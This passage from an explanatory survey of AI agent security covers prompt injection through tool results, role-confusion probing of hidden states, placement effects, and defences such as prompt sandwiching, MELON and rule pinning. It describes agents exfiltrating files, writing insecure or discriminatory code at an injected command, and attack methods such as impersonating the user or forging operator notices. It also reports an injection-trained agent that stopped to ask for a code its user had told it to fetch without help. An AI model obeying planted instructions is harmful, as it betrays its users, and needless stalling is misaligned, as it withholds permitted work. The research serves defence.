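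The stock simulation can't test that concern directly, since its agents had only the goals that the researchers gave them. It does show that the same model can both resist drift and accept correction. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered best from another model's drift and switched at once when the system message changed. Qwen3-235B did badly at both, probably because it followed the record each time instead of the current instruction.

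The two GPT models accepted a new goal from the system message, but in every run they ignored a user's request for a different one. This is the intended order of authority, and it protects an operator's rules. But if the system message gives such an agent the wrong goal, a user who notices may be unable to redirect it.

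## How a tool result comes to be obeyed as if the user had written it

In the drift experiments, agents could change course without anyone instructing them to, whereas a hijacked agent receives an instruction from a tool result instead of its user.

### What developers want models to do

OpenAI's *Model Spec* gives tool results, quoted text, images and attached files no authority by default, though users can delegate some to them. OpenAI wants the model to ignore instructions in such material that are clearly unrelated to the task, and to follow those that the user clearly intended and that carry little risk. If the user may have intended an instruction but following it could do serious damage, the model should ask the user. Otherwise it should make its best guess and tell the user prominently what it assumed.

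In the inbox example, an email asking its reader to send money has nothing to do with clearing out a mailbox, so the assistant should ignore the request. A notice from the user's employer asking staff to delete all messages about a finished project is harder to judge, because the user may well want to comply. But deleting the messages could do lasting harm, so the assistant should ask the user first.

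OpenAI also wants models to consider how much control the user has over the source. An instruction file in the project's folder deserves more trust than a stray text file among the user's downloads, and a random web page deserves none. Even explicit delegation has limits. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks the assistant to follow the security instructions on a company wiki, but someone has tampered with the page so that one step turns off two-factor authentication. The assistant should point this out and get confirmation before changing anything.

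Anthropic generally prefers judgement to strict rules and leaves such decisions to Claude, but it acknowledges that clear rules make a model harder to manipulate. A model can't reliably apply either company's policy unless it can tell which text came from a tool.

### Measuring whose words a model takes them to be

Role tags mark the role of each message in the stream of tokens that a model receives. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) investigates how much these tags affect the model's internal processing.

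A model might ignore a command in a web page because it identifies the text as coming from a tool, whatever the command's wording. Or it might detect a familiar kind of attack, such as a request to send a file of passwords to a stranger. The model behaves the same way in both cases, so Ye and colleagues examined its internal activity.

Each layer of a model computes a list of numbers for every token, called the token's *hidden state*. A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict something from hidden states, in this case each token's role. Ordinary conversations would be poor training data for this probe because text with a user tag usually also sounds like a user, so the probe could learn to recognise the style instead of the effect of the tag.

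Ye and colleagues avoided this by using passages of ordinary web text. They put each passage inside five different tags in turn, for system messages, user messages, the model's reasoning, its answers to the user and tool results. The words were identical every time, so the probe could only tell the five versions apart by the effect of the tag on the hidden states. For each token, the trained probe gives a probability for each role. The researchers call the probability for the user role "Userness":

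Userness(*t*) = *P*(user | *h*ₜ)

Here *h*ₜ is the hidden state of token *t*. A Userness of 0.8 means the probe assigns an 80% probability to the token being inside a user tag, based only on the model's internal state.

The researchers then tried the probe on a short conversation about gardening, using gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model that anyone can download. With the correct tags, the model's reasoning scored 85% on average for the reasoning role, while the user's messages and the model's answers scored 5% or less. When the researchers removed all the tags, the reasoning still scored 83%. When they put the whole conversation inside user tags, the reasoning scored 85% for the reasoning role and 2% for the user role, which they call Userness.

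The probe had learned only the effect of tags, yet it responded to style when the tags were missing or wrong. This suggests that text that sounds like a role produces much the same state inside the model as text tagged with that role, and that the state follows the style when the two conflict.

A prompt injection creates that kind of conflict when the attacker's command sounds like a user's but arrives as a tool result. To imitate this, the researchers took 200 real conversations and put the users' words inside tool tags. In four models, the words still had a Userness of 76% to 88%, and the probability for the tool role never exceeded 20%. The tag did have some effect, since Userness in one model fell from 99.7% with the correct tag to 87.6% with the tool tag. If the same holds for the email assistant, a stranger's message written like a user's request would register mostly as the user's,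 even though the harness had labelled it correctly.

### From role confusion to hijacking

Ye and colleagues call this *role confusion*, and they tested whether it predicts which attacks succeed. An agent had to summarise a web page that contained a command to send one of the user's files to an outside server. The researchers placed the same command in 212 framings, some of which claimed that it came from the user. They measured the Userness of the command alone, excluding the framing.

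Across 1,000 attempts, the attack success rate (the share in which the agent carried out the injected action) rose almost steadily with Userness, from 2% in the group with the lowest Userness to 70% in the group with the highest. Framings that claimed to come from the user made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5% by Userness. Stating in plain text that the user had written something moved the model's internal state towards the one a real user tag produces.

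A framing could also make a command more persuasive for reasons unrelated to its apparent source, but Userness still predicted success when the researchers compared only framings that claimed to come from the user. They also measured it before the agent wrote anything, so the agent's response can't have affected it. Their test with forged reasoning is better evidence of cause and effect. Models often relied on text that imitated their own reasoning as if they had produced it, and rewording the same argument in a different style cut the success rate from 61% to 10%.

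The same method may help explain why the later parts of a long system message have less influence on the model. The further a token was from the start of the context, the less strongly the model's internal state marked it as part of a system message. Inserting extra system tags did not change this.

Ye and colleagues probed only models with 20 billion to 120 billion parameters. Role confusion may be weaker in the leading commercial models, but outsiders can't run the same test on them because their developers don't give access to hidden states.

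### The same text in different places

An injection's surroundings also affect how agents respond to it. In *Where You Inject Matters*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) kept the injected text the same and changed where the agent found it. They gave agents 30 long jobs in coding, office work and everyday tasks such as banking and travel, and placed the injections in 36 locations, including files, reviews, calendar entries and chat messages. They counted only runs in which the agent had read the injected text, and used software to check whether the harmful action took place.

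In the coding jobs, an agent running on GPT-5.4 followed an injection 2.6 times as often when it appeared in a README or TODO file as when it appeared in a code or data file. The table shows the attack success rate, in per cent, for four of the seven harmful actions. For comparison, the top row shows the rate when the researchers added the same text to the end of the user's request.

| Where the text was | List every file in secret | Write insecure database code | Copy the system's account file | Write a discriminatory selection rule |
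|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's request | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| README file | 86 | 79 | 17 | 0 |
| TODO file | 61 | 59 | 0 | 4 |
| Code file | 19 | 11 | 2 | 10 |
| Data file | 30 | 28 | 5 | 5 |

OpenAI intends its models to place some extra trust in a project's own README. But a user who asks for a bug fix hasn't asked for a security hole in the database code, and adding one isn't low-risk. GPT-5.4 seems to have extended the file's legitimate authority to instructions the user wouldn't want. It did so selectively, almost never carrying out the three actions missing from the table, such as deleting the account file, when any of these files contained the instruction.

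The riskiest sources differed between agents. In the everyday tasks, GPT-4o was most vulnerable to text in web pages, local files and reviews, and Gemini 3.1 Pro to text in shared documents and calendar entries. A company that identifies the risky sources for one model would therefore have to do so again when it switches to another.

Text at the end of a document was somewhat more effective than text at the start. For GPT-4o, the success rates were 51% and 40%. The difference for GPT-5.4 in coding was negligible (13.0% and 12.6%). Guo and colleagues suggest that later text is more effective because it is closer to the agent's next action, which would match the advantage of recent text in studies of dilution.

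Longer jobs were safer. GPT-5.4 followed 24% of injections when the job was a single coding task, but only 11% when the job combined four or five. The researchers don't explain why, and they didn't test whether a missing user task adds to the effect.

### Changing the model's internal state

Guo and colleagues inferred trust from agents' behaviour. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, looked inside small models to find where an injected command takes effect. They began with pairs of user messages containing the same command. In each pair, one message asked the model to carry out the command, and the other asked it to summarise a note containing it.

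Probes could detect from the hidden states whether the command was an instruction or only data. In the strictest test, given one example of each, they scored the instruction higher about 92% of the time in both Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Quotation marks went with one kind of message in training and the other kind in testing, so a probe that relied on them would have failed. A classifier that used only features such as length, position and punctuation did no better than chance.

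The apparent conflict with Ye and colleagues' results may come from the different clues the two studies gave the models. In Yu and colleagues' test, the user's words showed how to treat the command. Ye and colleagues tested whether a tag alone could do so when the style of the text suggested otherwise. A model might interpret "summarise this note" correctly and still give too little weight to a tool tag.

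Yu and colleagues next tested whether this internal distinction affects what a model does. They ran Qwen on 100 pairs of requests, one needing a weather tool and the other a calculator. They then copied the component of the hidden state that separates instructions from data from the weather request into the run with the calculator request.

Copying this component in layers 8 to 16 never changed the model's choice of tool. In layers 18 to 22, it changed the choice in 82% to 98% of cases, while copying the rest of the hidden state did so in only 4% to 7%. The probes could detect the distinction in earlier layers, before changing the component had much effect. Both messages in each pair were genuine requests, so the test shows that the choice of tool is sensitive to this component, but it doesn't show that the model normally uses the component to decide whom to obey.

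The researchers also edited hidden states during attacks from AgentDojo, a public benchmark for prompt injection. The direction for their edits was the average difference in hidden states between earlier runs in which the agent was hijacked and runs in which it resisted. The edits cut the attack success rate by 50 to 56 percentage points when applied to the injected text or just before the agent's next action. In Qwen, the rate fell from 84% to about 30%. The same edit at a random position changed the rate by about one point.

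So researchers can undo a hijacking by editing the model's internals, but only if they know what to edit and where. The probes had easily detected the difference between instructions and data, but editing the model along that direction hardly affected attacks through Slack messages. Editing along a direction learned from simple tool outputs cut the success of similar attacks from 85% to 15%, but barely affected attacks through Slack or the agent's memory. In Llama, the method didn't help against attackers who adapted to it.

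Some edits also worked less well in longer runs. When the researchers edited a single position in layer 24 of Qwen, attacks succeeded in 25% of one-step runs but 84% of runs with three or more steps. Across runs of all lengths, attacks succeeded 54% of the time with the single-position edit and 32% of the time when the entire tool result was edited. One possible explanation is that the model could still draw on the parts of the injected text that the single edit missed.

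Yu and colleagues used only models from 2024 with at most 9 billion parameters, so these layers and percentages are weak evidence about current agents.

### How well current models resist

Most recent models ignore ordinary injections most of the time. The table shows the percentage of injections that eight models followed, out of those they read, in Guo and colleagues' three sets of jobs. Every injection used the same well-known form of attack.

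| Model | Coding | Office work | Everyday tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.0 | 2.6 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.2 | 3.8 | 0.3 |
| Grok 4.6 | 14.4 | 6.6 | 0.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 19.0 | 21.5 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0 | 65.3 | 19.3 |
| GPT-4o | not tested | not tested | 43.6 |

The improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5.6 is large, and the test didn't include newer models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. But recent models aren't all resistant, as Gemini 3.1 Pro shows. Even at Claude Opus 5's 2.6% rate in office work, about one attack in 38 succeeds, and an attacker can send far more than 38 emails.

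When an injection attack fails, the agent has often ignored the injected text without telling the user. This protects the user on that occasion, but they don't learn that someone tried to hijack the agent. When GPT-4o read an injection and the attack failed, it had ignored the text in 81% of cases and explicitly rejected it in fewer than 1%. GPT-5.4 explicitly rejected the text in 33% of such cases and ignored it in the rest.

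### Recognising the source or recognising the attack

Ye and colleagues argue that models resist injections mainly because they have learned to recognise familiar attacks. In their agent tests, a standard injection succeeded at most 2% of the time against every model except gpt-oss-20b. Yet gpt-oss-120b, one of the resistant models, was also among the four whose internal states barely reflected the tool tag. The paper also cites earlier research in which human testers, who could adapt their attacks, succeeded nearly 100% of the time against models with almost perfect benchmark scores.

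An experiment by Guo and colleagues supports this view. They trained a small model to write injections that would work on GPT-4o, then tried its attacks on GPT-5.4 without further training. These succeeded in a third of 30 test cases. Three standard attack templates failed every time, even when placed in the same locations. The text that worked imitated a message from the user, as role confusion would predict.

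The results for GPT-5-mini may support the same conclusion. The model followed none of the injections in the everyday tasks, but about a fifth of those in coding and office work. The everyday tasks came from AgentDojo, which has been public since 2024, so OpenAI may have trained its models on similar attacks. But the harmful actions also differed, and a model may be less likely to make an unexpected bank transfer than to list some files.

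The strongest counterevidence comes from putting the same instruction in a user's request and in a README file. GPT-5.4 always wrote the discriminatory selection rule when the instruction was in the request, and never when it was in the README. Familiar wording can't explain the difference because the wording was identical, so the model must have responded to something about where the text came from.

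The model may have relied on clues other than the role tag. A README also has a file name, a typical style and other documentation around the injected text, and any of these could show the model that the user didn't write it. Inferring the source from such clues works well until somebody fakes them, and an attacker who can edit a file controls many of them. A model could therefore be good at recognising sources in ordinary use and still be deceived by a convincing imitation of its user.

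Developers could settle much of this by running role probes on their own models before and after training them to resist injections. If the training teaches a model to recognise sources, the probe should start to classify user-style text in a tool result as tool text. If the model has only learned more attack patterns, it would refuse more often, but the probe's readings would stay much the same.

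Whether an agent recognises the source of a request or only attack patterns also matters to people who never encounter an attack. Ye and colleagues point out that an agent that protects itself by distrusting suspicious requests must also distrust such requests from its user. If the user asks the email assistant to forward a bank statement to an accountant, an assistant that only recognises attack patterns may refuse because the request looks like data theft. An assistant that recognises the source can forward the statement for the user and ignore the same request in a stranger's email.

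## Whether losing the task makes hijacking easier

An assistant that has lost track of the user's task should be easier to hijack with an instruction planted in an email. The reasoning is that an agent reads its goal from the context at each step, the user's instruction is the main competitor to any other instruction there, and models give some authority to instructions in tool results. If the user's instruction fades or disappears, the planted one should gain influence.

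All three premises are largely true, though each has exceptions. The conclusion is plausible, but the experiments that come closest to testing it changed other things besides how well the agent kept track of its task.

### The three premises

The first premise follows from the agent loop, since a model retains nothing between calls. But the request isn't the only part of the context that reflects the goal. In the goal-drift experiments, agents often followed the record of past actions instead of the system message. An agent whose context no longer contains the request may therefore continue the task from that record alone.

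The second premise is that the user's instruction normally drives what the agent does, while tool results mostly supply facts and details. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence against prompt injection based on this premise. Before each tool call, the defence weakens anything in the tool results that works as a command, then reruns the step. If the agent no longer makes the call, the defence blocks it. In tests with four models, this stopped every standard attack and reduced performance on ordinary tasks by only about 3%. If ordinary tool calls had depended heavily on commands in tool results, the defence would have blocked many more of them.

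*CausalArmor* (2026) measures influence more directly, by removing one part of the context and checking how much less likely an action becomes. In ordinary runs, the user's request has the most influence on sensitive actions. When an injection succeeds, the request's influence collapses and the injected passage dominates. An agent carrying out an attacker's instruction is by definition no longer acting on the user's, so this collapse doesn't prove that a weakened request lets the attacker in. To show that the request weakened first, someone would have to measure its influence before the agent read the injection.

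*LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that the user's instructions compete with an attacker's. In the software studied, a model reads the user's request and lists what the agent may do, such as which accounts it may pay. After compaction, the model wrote this list from a summary, which sometimes still contained an attacker's account number. The attacker's account ended up on the list in 44 of 58 cases (76%) when the user's task didn't name a payee, and in 47 of 95 cases (49%) when it did. The model was listing permissions, not choosing an agent's next action, and the two sets of tasks may have differed in other ways. But the result fits the idea that a specific instruction from the user makes a model less likely to follow someone else's.

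The premise that losing the task makes hijacking easier fails when an injected goal doesn't compete with the task. *Hidden in Memory* (2026), a study of attacks through an agent's stored memory, reports that injected goals work best when a model mistakes them for useful background, such as a user preference or a step in the usual workflow. The agent can then serve both the user and the attacker. Goals far removed from the task are easier to ignore because they conflict with it. Keeping track of the task therefore protects an agent well against an email that asks for a bank transfer during a clean-up, but less well against one that poses as advice on how to clean up.

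Role confusion, in which a model mistakes text from a tool for the user's own words, supports the third premise. Developers also can't simply train models to give tool results no authority, because some tasks depend on tool results having some. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that needed a verification code to change a password and could fetch the code with its tools. The original model fetched the code and finished the task. After training against prompt injection, the model stopped and asked the user for the code, although the user had told it to finish without help.

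Such training can make an agent much worse at ordinary tasks. On AgentDyn, a benchmark in which other people's content may include instructions that the agent should follow, an existing training method cut the attack success rate against Google's Gemma-4-12B from 53% to 1%, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks the model completed from 62% to 46%. Dhouib and colleagues' method cut the attack success rate to 1.6% and kept ordinary task completion at 60%, though they didn't test it against attackers who adapt to the defence. If an agent gives planted text this little authority, losing track of its task may not make it much easier to hijack.

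### A toy example

The following numbers are invented to illustrate the argument. Suppose three things compete to determine the agent's next action, namely the user's request, an instruction in a tool result, and a default habit such as stopping to ask what to do. Each has a weight, and the chance that the agent follows the tool result is its share of the total:

*w*(tool) / (*w*(user) + *w*(tool) + *w*(habit))

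| Situation | User | Tool text | Habit | Chance of following the tool text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task intact | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 10% |
| Task diluted | 0.27 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 24% |
| Task deleted | 0 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 67% |
| Task intact, persuasive injection | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 46% |
| Task deleted, strong habit of asking | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 10% |
| Task and tool text both cut by 70% | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 9% |

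The tool text has the same weight in each of the first three rows, but the attacker's chances rise from 10% to 67% because the original task no longer competes with that text.

In the fourth row, the agent remembers its task perfectly and still follows the attacker almost half the time. This is more often than it follows an ordinary injection when its task is diluted, so an agent can be hijacked without forgetting its task.

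The last two rows show that the effect of forgetting depends on what the agent does when it has no task and on whether it forgets the injected text too. An agent that stops and asks whenever it lacks instructions is no easier to hijack without its task than with it. If compaction shrinks the injected text as much as the user's request, the attacker gains nothing from it.

The example also assumes that losing the task leaves the other weights unchanged, which may be wrong. A model with no real request for comparison might more easily mistake a planted instruction for the user's, or it might equally become more cautious.

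### Running an agent with its task hidden

The closest thing to a direct test is a by-product of another defence, *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which has the agent work out each step twice. One run is normal. In the other, the software hides the user's task and the agent's earlier actions, keeps the tool results, and adds a neutral prompt. If the normal run makes a tool call similar to one from the hidden-task run, the call probably didn't depend on the user's task, so MELON stops the agent.

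A simpler detector would raise the alarm whenever the agent called any tool in the hidden-task run. Zhu and colleagues decided against this because it would interrupt too much legitimate work. Many injections that fail to redirect the agent while it has its task may still trigger tool calls once the task is hidden. A hijacked agent that has its task also sometimes finishes the user's job before starting the attacker's, whereas the agent with no task starts the attacker's immediately.

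That is what the argument predicts, but the neutral prompt tells the model to follow any instructions in the content before summarising it. In one of the prompt's two worked examples, the model carries out an instruction it found in a file. An agent that has merely lost its task hasn't been told to obey whatever it reads. In terms of the toy example, the prompt both removes the user's weight and raises the tool text's weight. Zhu and colleagues also don't report how many injections worked only when the task was hidden.

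MELON also tests a version of its defence that deletes the task without adding the neutral prompt. With GPT-4o and the most effective attack, 2.7% of attempts got past this version, compared with 0.95% for the normal version and 51% with no defence. MELON catches an attack only if the hidden-task run makes a similar call, so GPT-4o must have followed most of these injections even without the prompt's invitation to obey. The paper doesn't specify whether the worked examples stayed in. But these injections would have succeeded with the task in place too. Showing that losing the task makes hijacking easier would require counting injections that fail with the task in place but succeed without it, which this comparison doesn't do.

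Zhu and colleagues also replaced the neutral prompt with other small tasks, such as checking grammar or translating. Between 0.95% and 1.43% of attacks succeeded, so the choice of task hardly mattered. It isn't clear whether these prompts also told the model to follow instructions.

An agent that has lost its task won't necessarily stop and ask the way the safe agent in the toy example does. If a model sees only old tool results, it may treat them as examples and make further calls that look plausible but serve no purpose.

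### Repeating the user's request

If a weak request helps attackers, strengthening it should make their attacks succeed less often. The simplest way is to repeat the request after each tool result, a defence known as prompt sandwiching. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark, tested this defence on GPT-4o. The success rate of the paper's strongest attack fell from 57.7% to 27.8%. GPT-4o also completed more tasks when nobody was attacking it, up from 69% to 86%, presumably because the repetition emphasised the original instructions.

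Later tests found smaller and less consistent benefits. The table shows attack success rates in per cent.

| Test | Model | Request given once | Request repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debenedetti and colleagues, strongest attack | GPT-4o | 57.7 | 27.8 |
| Zhu and colleagues, average of four attacks | GPT-4o | 16.1 | 9.2 |
| Zhu and colleagues, average of four attacks | o3-mini | 15.8 | 6.7 |
| Zhu and colleagues, average of four attacks | Llama-3.3-70B | 28.5 | 18.3 |
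| Dhouib and colleagues, AgentDojo | Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | 11.7 | 6.3 |
| Dhouib and colleagues, AgentDyn | Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | 17.6 | 11.9 |
| Dhouib and colleagues, AgentDojo | Gemma-4-12B | 39.5 | 34.1 |
| Dhouib and colleagues, AgentDyn | Gemma-4-12B | 53.4 | 56.1 |

*Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) found a similar pattern in three more models. Repeating the request cut the success rate of the strongest attack from 26% to 15% in one model, 22% to 12% in another and 30% to 17% in the third.

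Repeating the user's request usually reduces hijacking, often by about half, but it barely helped Gemma on AgentDojo and may have made it slightly more vulnerable on AgentDyn. The improvement in ordinary work hasn't held up either. In Dhouib and colleagues' tests, repetition lowered Gemma's score on one tool-use benchmark from 57 to 33 and Nemotron's on another from 21 to 13.

All these tests used fixed attacks. Debenedetti and colleagues doubted that the defence would survive an attacker who adapted to it, and *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) confirmed this. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the prompting defences tested in that paper. An automated search that revised its attacks based on the results succeeded more than 95% of the time against prompt sandwiching. Competition participants found another 178 successful attacks.

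A common technique in these attacks was to present the attacker's job as something the agent had to do before it could finish the user's. Repeating the user's request does little to prevent this, because the agent hasn't lost track of the task and treats the attacker's job as part of it. This matches the fourth row of the toy example, where the user's request has its full weight but the injection is persuasive.

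Even the successful tests don't show that forgetting caused the hijackings. The request never left the context, and AgentDojo's tasks are short, with at most about 7,000 tokens of data. Repeating the request gives it more emphasis, but it also means the tool result is no longer the last thing the model reads before it acts.

### What the agent reads last

In *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) moved the tool definitions from near the start of the context to the end, after the newest tool result, without repeating the request. They tested this on AgentDojo's banking and Slack tasks using Qwen3-8B, a small model, with its reasoning turned off.

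Hijacking fell from 48% to 29% in the banking tasks and from 68% to 54% in the Slack tasks. By AgentDojo's stricter measure, which requires the agent to achieve the attacker's whole goal, it fell from 34% to 19% in banking and from 60% to 35% in Slack. The tool definitions contained no reminder of what the user wanted, so putting other text after an injection can make it less effective. This may explain some of the benefit of repeating the user's request.

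Hijacking went down even though the change also put the user's request further from the agent's next action. If distance weakened only the request, hijacking should have gone up, so the injection seems to have lost more influence from the move than the request did. Another possible explanation is that the unfamiliar layout made this small model worse at calling tools in general, including the ones the attacker wanted.

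Debenedetti and colleagues' results also suggest that an injection's position affects how often it succeeds. Their injections worked best near the end of a tool result, succeeding against GPT-4o up to 70% of the time. Placing an injection there therefore gives an attacker an advantage even when the agent has its full task.

### When the agent decides

If losing the task matters, it may also matter whether the agent loses it before or after reading the injection. Jia and colleagues measured when an agent's decision takes shape. They replayed each run up to the step at which the agent first read the injection, then reran the rest several times from that same point. For each starting point *s*, *p*(*s*) is the share of reruns in which the agent complied with the injection, and *ȳ* is the overall share. They then calculated:

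*V* = Var[*p*(*s*)] / (*ȳ*(1 − *ȳ*))

*V* is 1 if each starting point either always or never leads to compliance, so the outcome is settled once the agent has read the injection. It is 0 if compliance is equally likely from every starting point, so the outcome depends entirely on what happens afterwards.

For Qwen3-8B without reasoning, *V* was 0.91. The context at the moment of reading almost determined whether the agent would comply, even though only 29% of the agents that complied in the banking tasks did so in that step. With reasoning turned on, *V* fell to 0.62, because the model made part of the decision while reasoning.

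This suggests that an agent without reasoning is most at risk if it has already lost its task when it opens the malicious email. Losing the task later might matter less, because the agent has mostly decided by then whether to follow the injection. But none of these runs included compaction, which changes the context after the agent has read the injection and could change that decision.

### Why forgetting may not help the attacker

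Compaction seldom leaves an agent with no task. The experiments on lost constraints showed that summaries usually keep the goal but omit its limits. For example, an assistant whose summary includes the instruction to clean up the inbox still has a task that competes with an emailed request for money.

The assistant may have lost the instruction "don't act until told". That makes no difference to the request for money, but it could matter a great deal if an email claims that a folder of old invoices is ready for deletion. The instruction gives the assistant a direct reason not to delete anything, and if it is no longer in the context, deleting the folder looks like progress on the user's task. *Hidden in Memory* also found that models have the most trouble ignoring requests of this kind. Losing a limit should therefore help attackers most when they want something close to what the user wants,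 though nobody seems to have tested this.

Chen found that text an agent reads can also bias compaction into dropping a rule, so an attacker doesn't have to rely on the rule being lost by chance.

Forgetting can also work against the attacker, because compaction may remove the injected text, including details the agent needs to follow it, such as the account number for a payment. Fei and colleagues examined 1,472 summaries of sessions in which an agent had read an injection. Of these, 918 (62%) left out the attacker's account number, email address or web address.

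This protection is not fully dependable. When the researchers lengthened sessions by adding harmless tool calls before or after the malicious item, summaries written with Claude Code's default prompt kept the attacker's details about as often as before, or more often. An agent can also reopen the malicious item. In 80 sessions, the summary had dropped the attacker's details but the permission list was loose enough to allow the attacker's action. The agent carried out that action in 26 of them, each time after rereading the item.

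When an assistant's context is compacted, the summary may drop both the user's request and an attacker's instructions in an email. The email is still in the inbox, so the assistant may read it again while doing its job. But the assistant often can't recover the user's request, which is lost unless the harness kept a copy. As a result, only the attacker's instructions might return to the context.

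### Attacks later in a task

If agents gradually lose hold of their tasks, injections should work better the later they come. *Where You Inject Matters*, by Guo and colleagues, reports the reverse for GPT-5.4, which followed fewer injections in longer jobs. In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, Rashidi (2026) also found that injections succeeded less often the later they came, and recorded why individual attacks failed. Rashidi tested a GPT-4o-mini agent on 20 scenarios that each needed three tool calls, and varied the injection's position from the first tool's result to the fifth's. The table shows the number of runs with each outcome.

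| Position of the injection | Followed | Met but not followed | Never met | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First tool | 12 | 6 | 2 | 60% |
| Second | 4 | 3 | 13 | 20% |
| Third | 2 | 5 | 13 | 10% |
| Fourth | 0 | 4 | 16 | 0% |
| Fifth | 0 | 1 | 19 | 0% |

From the second position on, most attacks failed because the agent finished before it reached the injection. The fall in attack success from 60% to zero is therefore weak evidence of how well agents resist later in a task. Among the agents that did meet the injection, 12 of 18 followed it in the first position, 4 of 7 in the second and 2 of 7 in the third. This share should have risen if forgetting the task made agents easier to hijack, but seven runs at each later position are far too few to establish a trend.

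Rashidi repeated the experiment with Claude Haiku 4.5, which never followed an injection at any position, partly because it made fewer tool calls.

Neither result is strong evidence against the argument. Three to five tool calls hardly dilute the user's request and wouldn't trigger compaction in a normal harness. Guo and colleagues' jobs were longer, but the researchers didn't remove the task from any of them. The results also show that a simple count of successful attacks can mislead, because a long task changes how many injections an agent encounters as well as how it responds.

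### The missing experiment

Nobody seems to have published the experiment that would settle the question. It would use the same agent and the same injections, and change only how much of the user's task was left. In one condition, the agent would have the whole request. In the others, the researchers would dilute the request with harmless text, or remove its limits, its goal or all of it. Filler would keep the context length and the injection's position the same. Unlike in MELON, no prompt would tell the agent to follow instructions it came across.

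The experiment would need control runs without an injection for every condition, since an agent with no task may call tools at random. Some injections should be unrelated to the user's task and others close to it, because losing a limit on the task may affect the two kinds differently. The researchers should restore the full request in some runs to check that this undoes the effect. Among runs with an injection, they should count only those in which the agent read it.

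Jia and colleagues' method would suit this well. Researchers could replay a run up to the point where the agent reads the injection, edit the task, and rerun the rest. They would need many reruns because two runs of the same task by a reasoning agent can disagree up to 35% of the time. They would also need enough different tasks, since an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 24%, as in the toy example, would take about 110 independent attempts per condition.

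The condition without the limits would be the most informative, because it is closest to what ordinary summaries do. If injections succeeded more often there, any harness that summarises an agent's history could be making the agent easier to hijack. If they succeeded more often only when the whole task was missing, the risk would come mainly from harnesses that cut off the oldest messages.

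## Keeping the user's instructions in force

A harness can't rely on summaries to preserve the user's instructions, but it can add those instructions to the model's context again, or check the actions the model attempts and block them when necessary.

### Pinning a rule

*Pinning* means storing an instruction outside the history that can be compressed and putting it back into the context unchanged. In Chen's version, the harness copies each rule into a buffer that compaction can't alter. After every compaction it reinserts the exact wording, and at each step it checks that the context still implies the rule.

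Pinning cut violations from 30% to 0% across the seven models in Chen's main study. The pinned rule took up about 47 tokens, slightly more than the whole request in the inbox example. Pinning didn't make the agents overcautious. Chen gave three models tasks that the rules allowed, such as emailing a colleague or buying something under the spending limit. The agents completed 99% of these with a pinned rule, compared with 90% when the rule stayed in its original place in the full history.

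Chen also tried a prompt that marked tool results as untrusted data. Agents still broke the rule 43% of the time, about as often as with no defence (40%), because a warning about tool results can't restore a rule that the summary left out.

Pinning a rule keeps compaction from removing it, but doesn't stop later text from weakening its influence. The harness reinserts the rule once per compaction, and new tool results then accumulate after it, as they did after the original request. Chen's agents received the forbidden request soon after compaction, so the results don't show how well agents follow a pinned rule 100,000 tokens later.

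### Why a forged notice can still lift a pinned rule

Chen then tried to get agents to abandon a pinned rule, running each test 60 times. Pinning 15 unrelated rules alongside it had no effect. When a tool result included a notice that the rule no longer applied, agents broke the rule in only 2% of runs after the harness had summarised the notice. Violations rose to 17% when the notice impersonated the operator and was in the recent part of the context, which compaction had left unchanged. They fell to 10% when Chen labelled the pinned rule as coming from the operator and said that nothing in the conversation could change it. That drop, from about ten runs to six, could be chance.

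The label can't solve the problem because it is text in the same stream as the forgery, and the model can't check either one against anything outside that stream. It has to judge by wording and position, and an attacker can copy an official style. Role tags are harder to forge because the harness adds them, but in the experiments on role confusion, models often went by a passage's style instead of its tag.

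Someone who receives a suspicious letter from their bank can phone the bank to check. Chen argues that agents similarly need a trusted channel for the operator's authority that doesn't run through the text. For the inbox, the only way to lift "don't act until told" could be a button in the email app, which no email can press. The model might still believe an email claiming that the user had lifted the rule, so the harness would also have to block deletions until the user pressed the button.

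### Finding the constraints to pin

An operator can mark company policies for pinning in advance, but users mention constraints in the middle of ordinary requests. When Wang and colleagues told the summarising model in its prompt to look for these constraints, retention in their chat histories rose from 1% to 25% with one model and from 3% to 38% with another.

Their *constraint extractor* did much better. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, reads each user message as it arrives. It also reads the assistant's previous message, but only to interpret phrases like "do that going forward". If the user's message contains an instruction meant to last, the extractor adds a one-sentence version to a register, unless it is already there. After compaction, the harness appends the register to the summary. The table shows the results in per cent, averaged over several compaction methods.

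| Type of history | Constraints kept in the summary | Constraints in the register | Compliance with the summary alone | Compliance with the register added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-using agents | 11.6 | 93.7 | 54.4 | 96.2 |
| Long research sessions | 5.4 | 95.1 | 53.7 | 96.3 |
| Ordinary chats | 1.1 | 90.3 | 53.9 | 93.4 |

The compliance test offered the model two possible responses, so the 54% without the register is close to guessing. The extractor takes at most 13 seconds to process a 100,000-token history because it skips the tool results, which make up most of an agent's context.

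The extractor did worst on constraints about what the assistant may do, such as "don't act until told". It caught 88% of these on average and 83% in the chats, compared with 97% of preferences such as metric units. Even a complete register might not be enough, since deletions still occurred in 13 of 100 sessions when the constraint was restated in the rebuilt inbox. A safer design would store the user's original request along with its limits.

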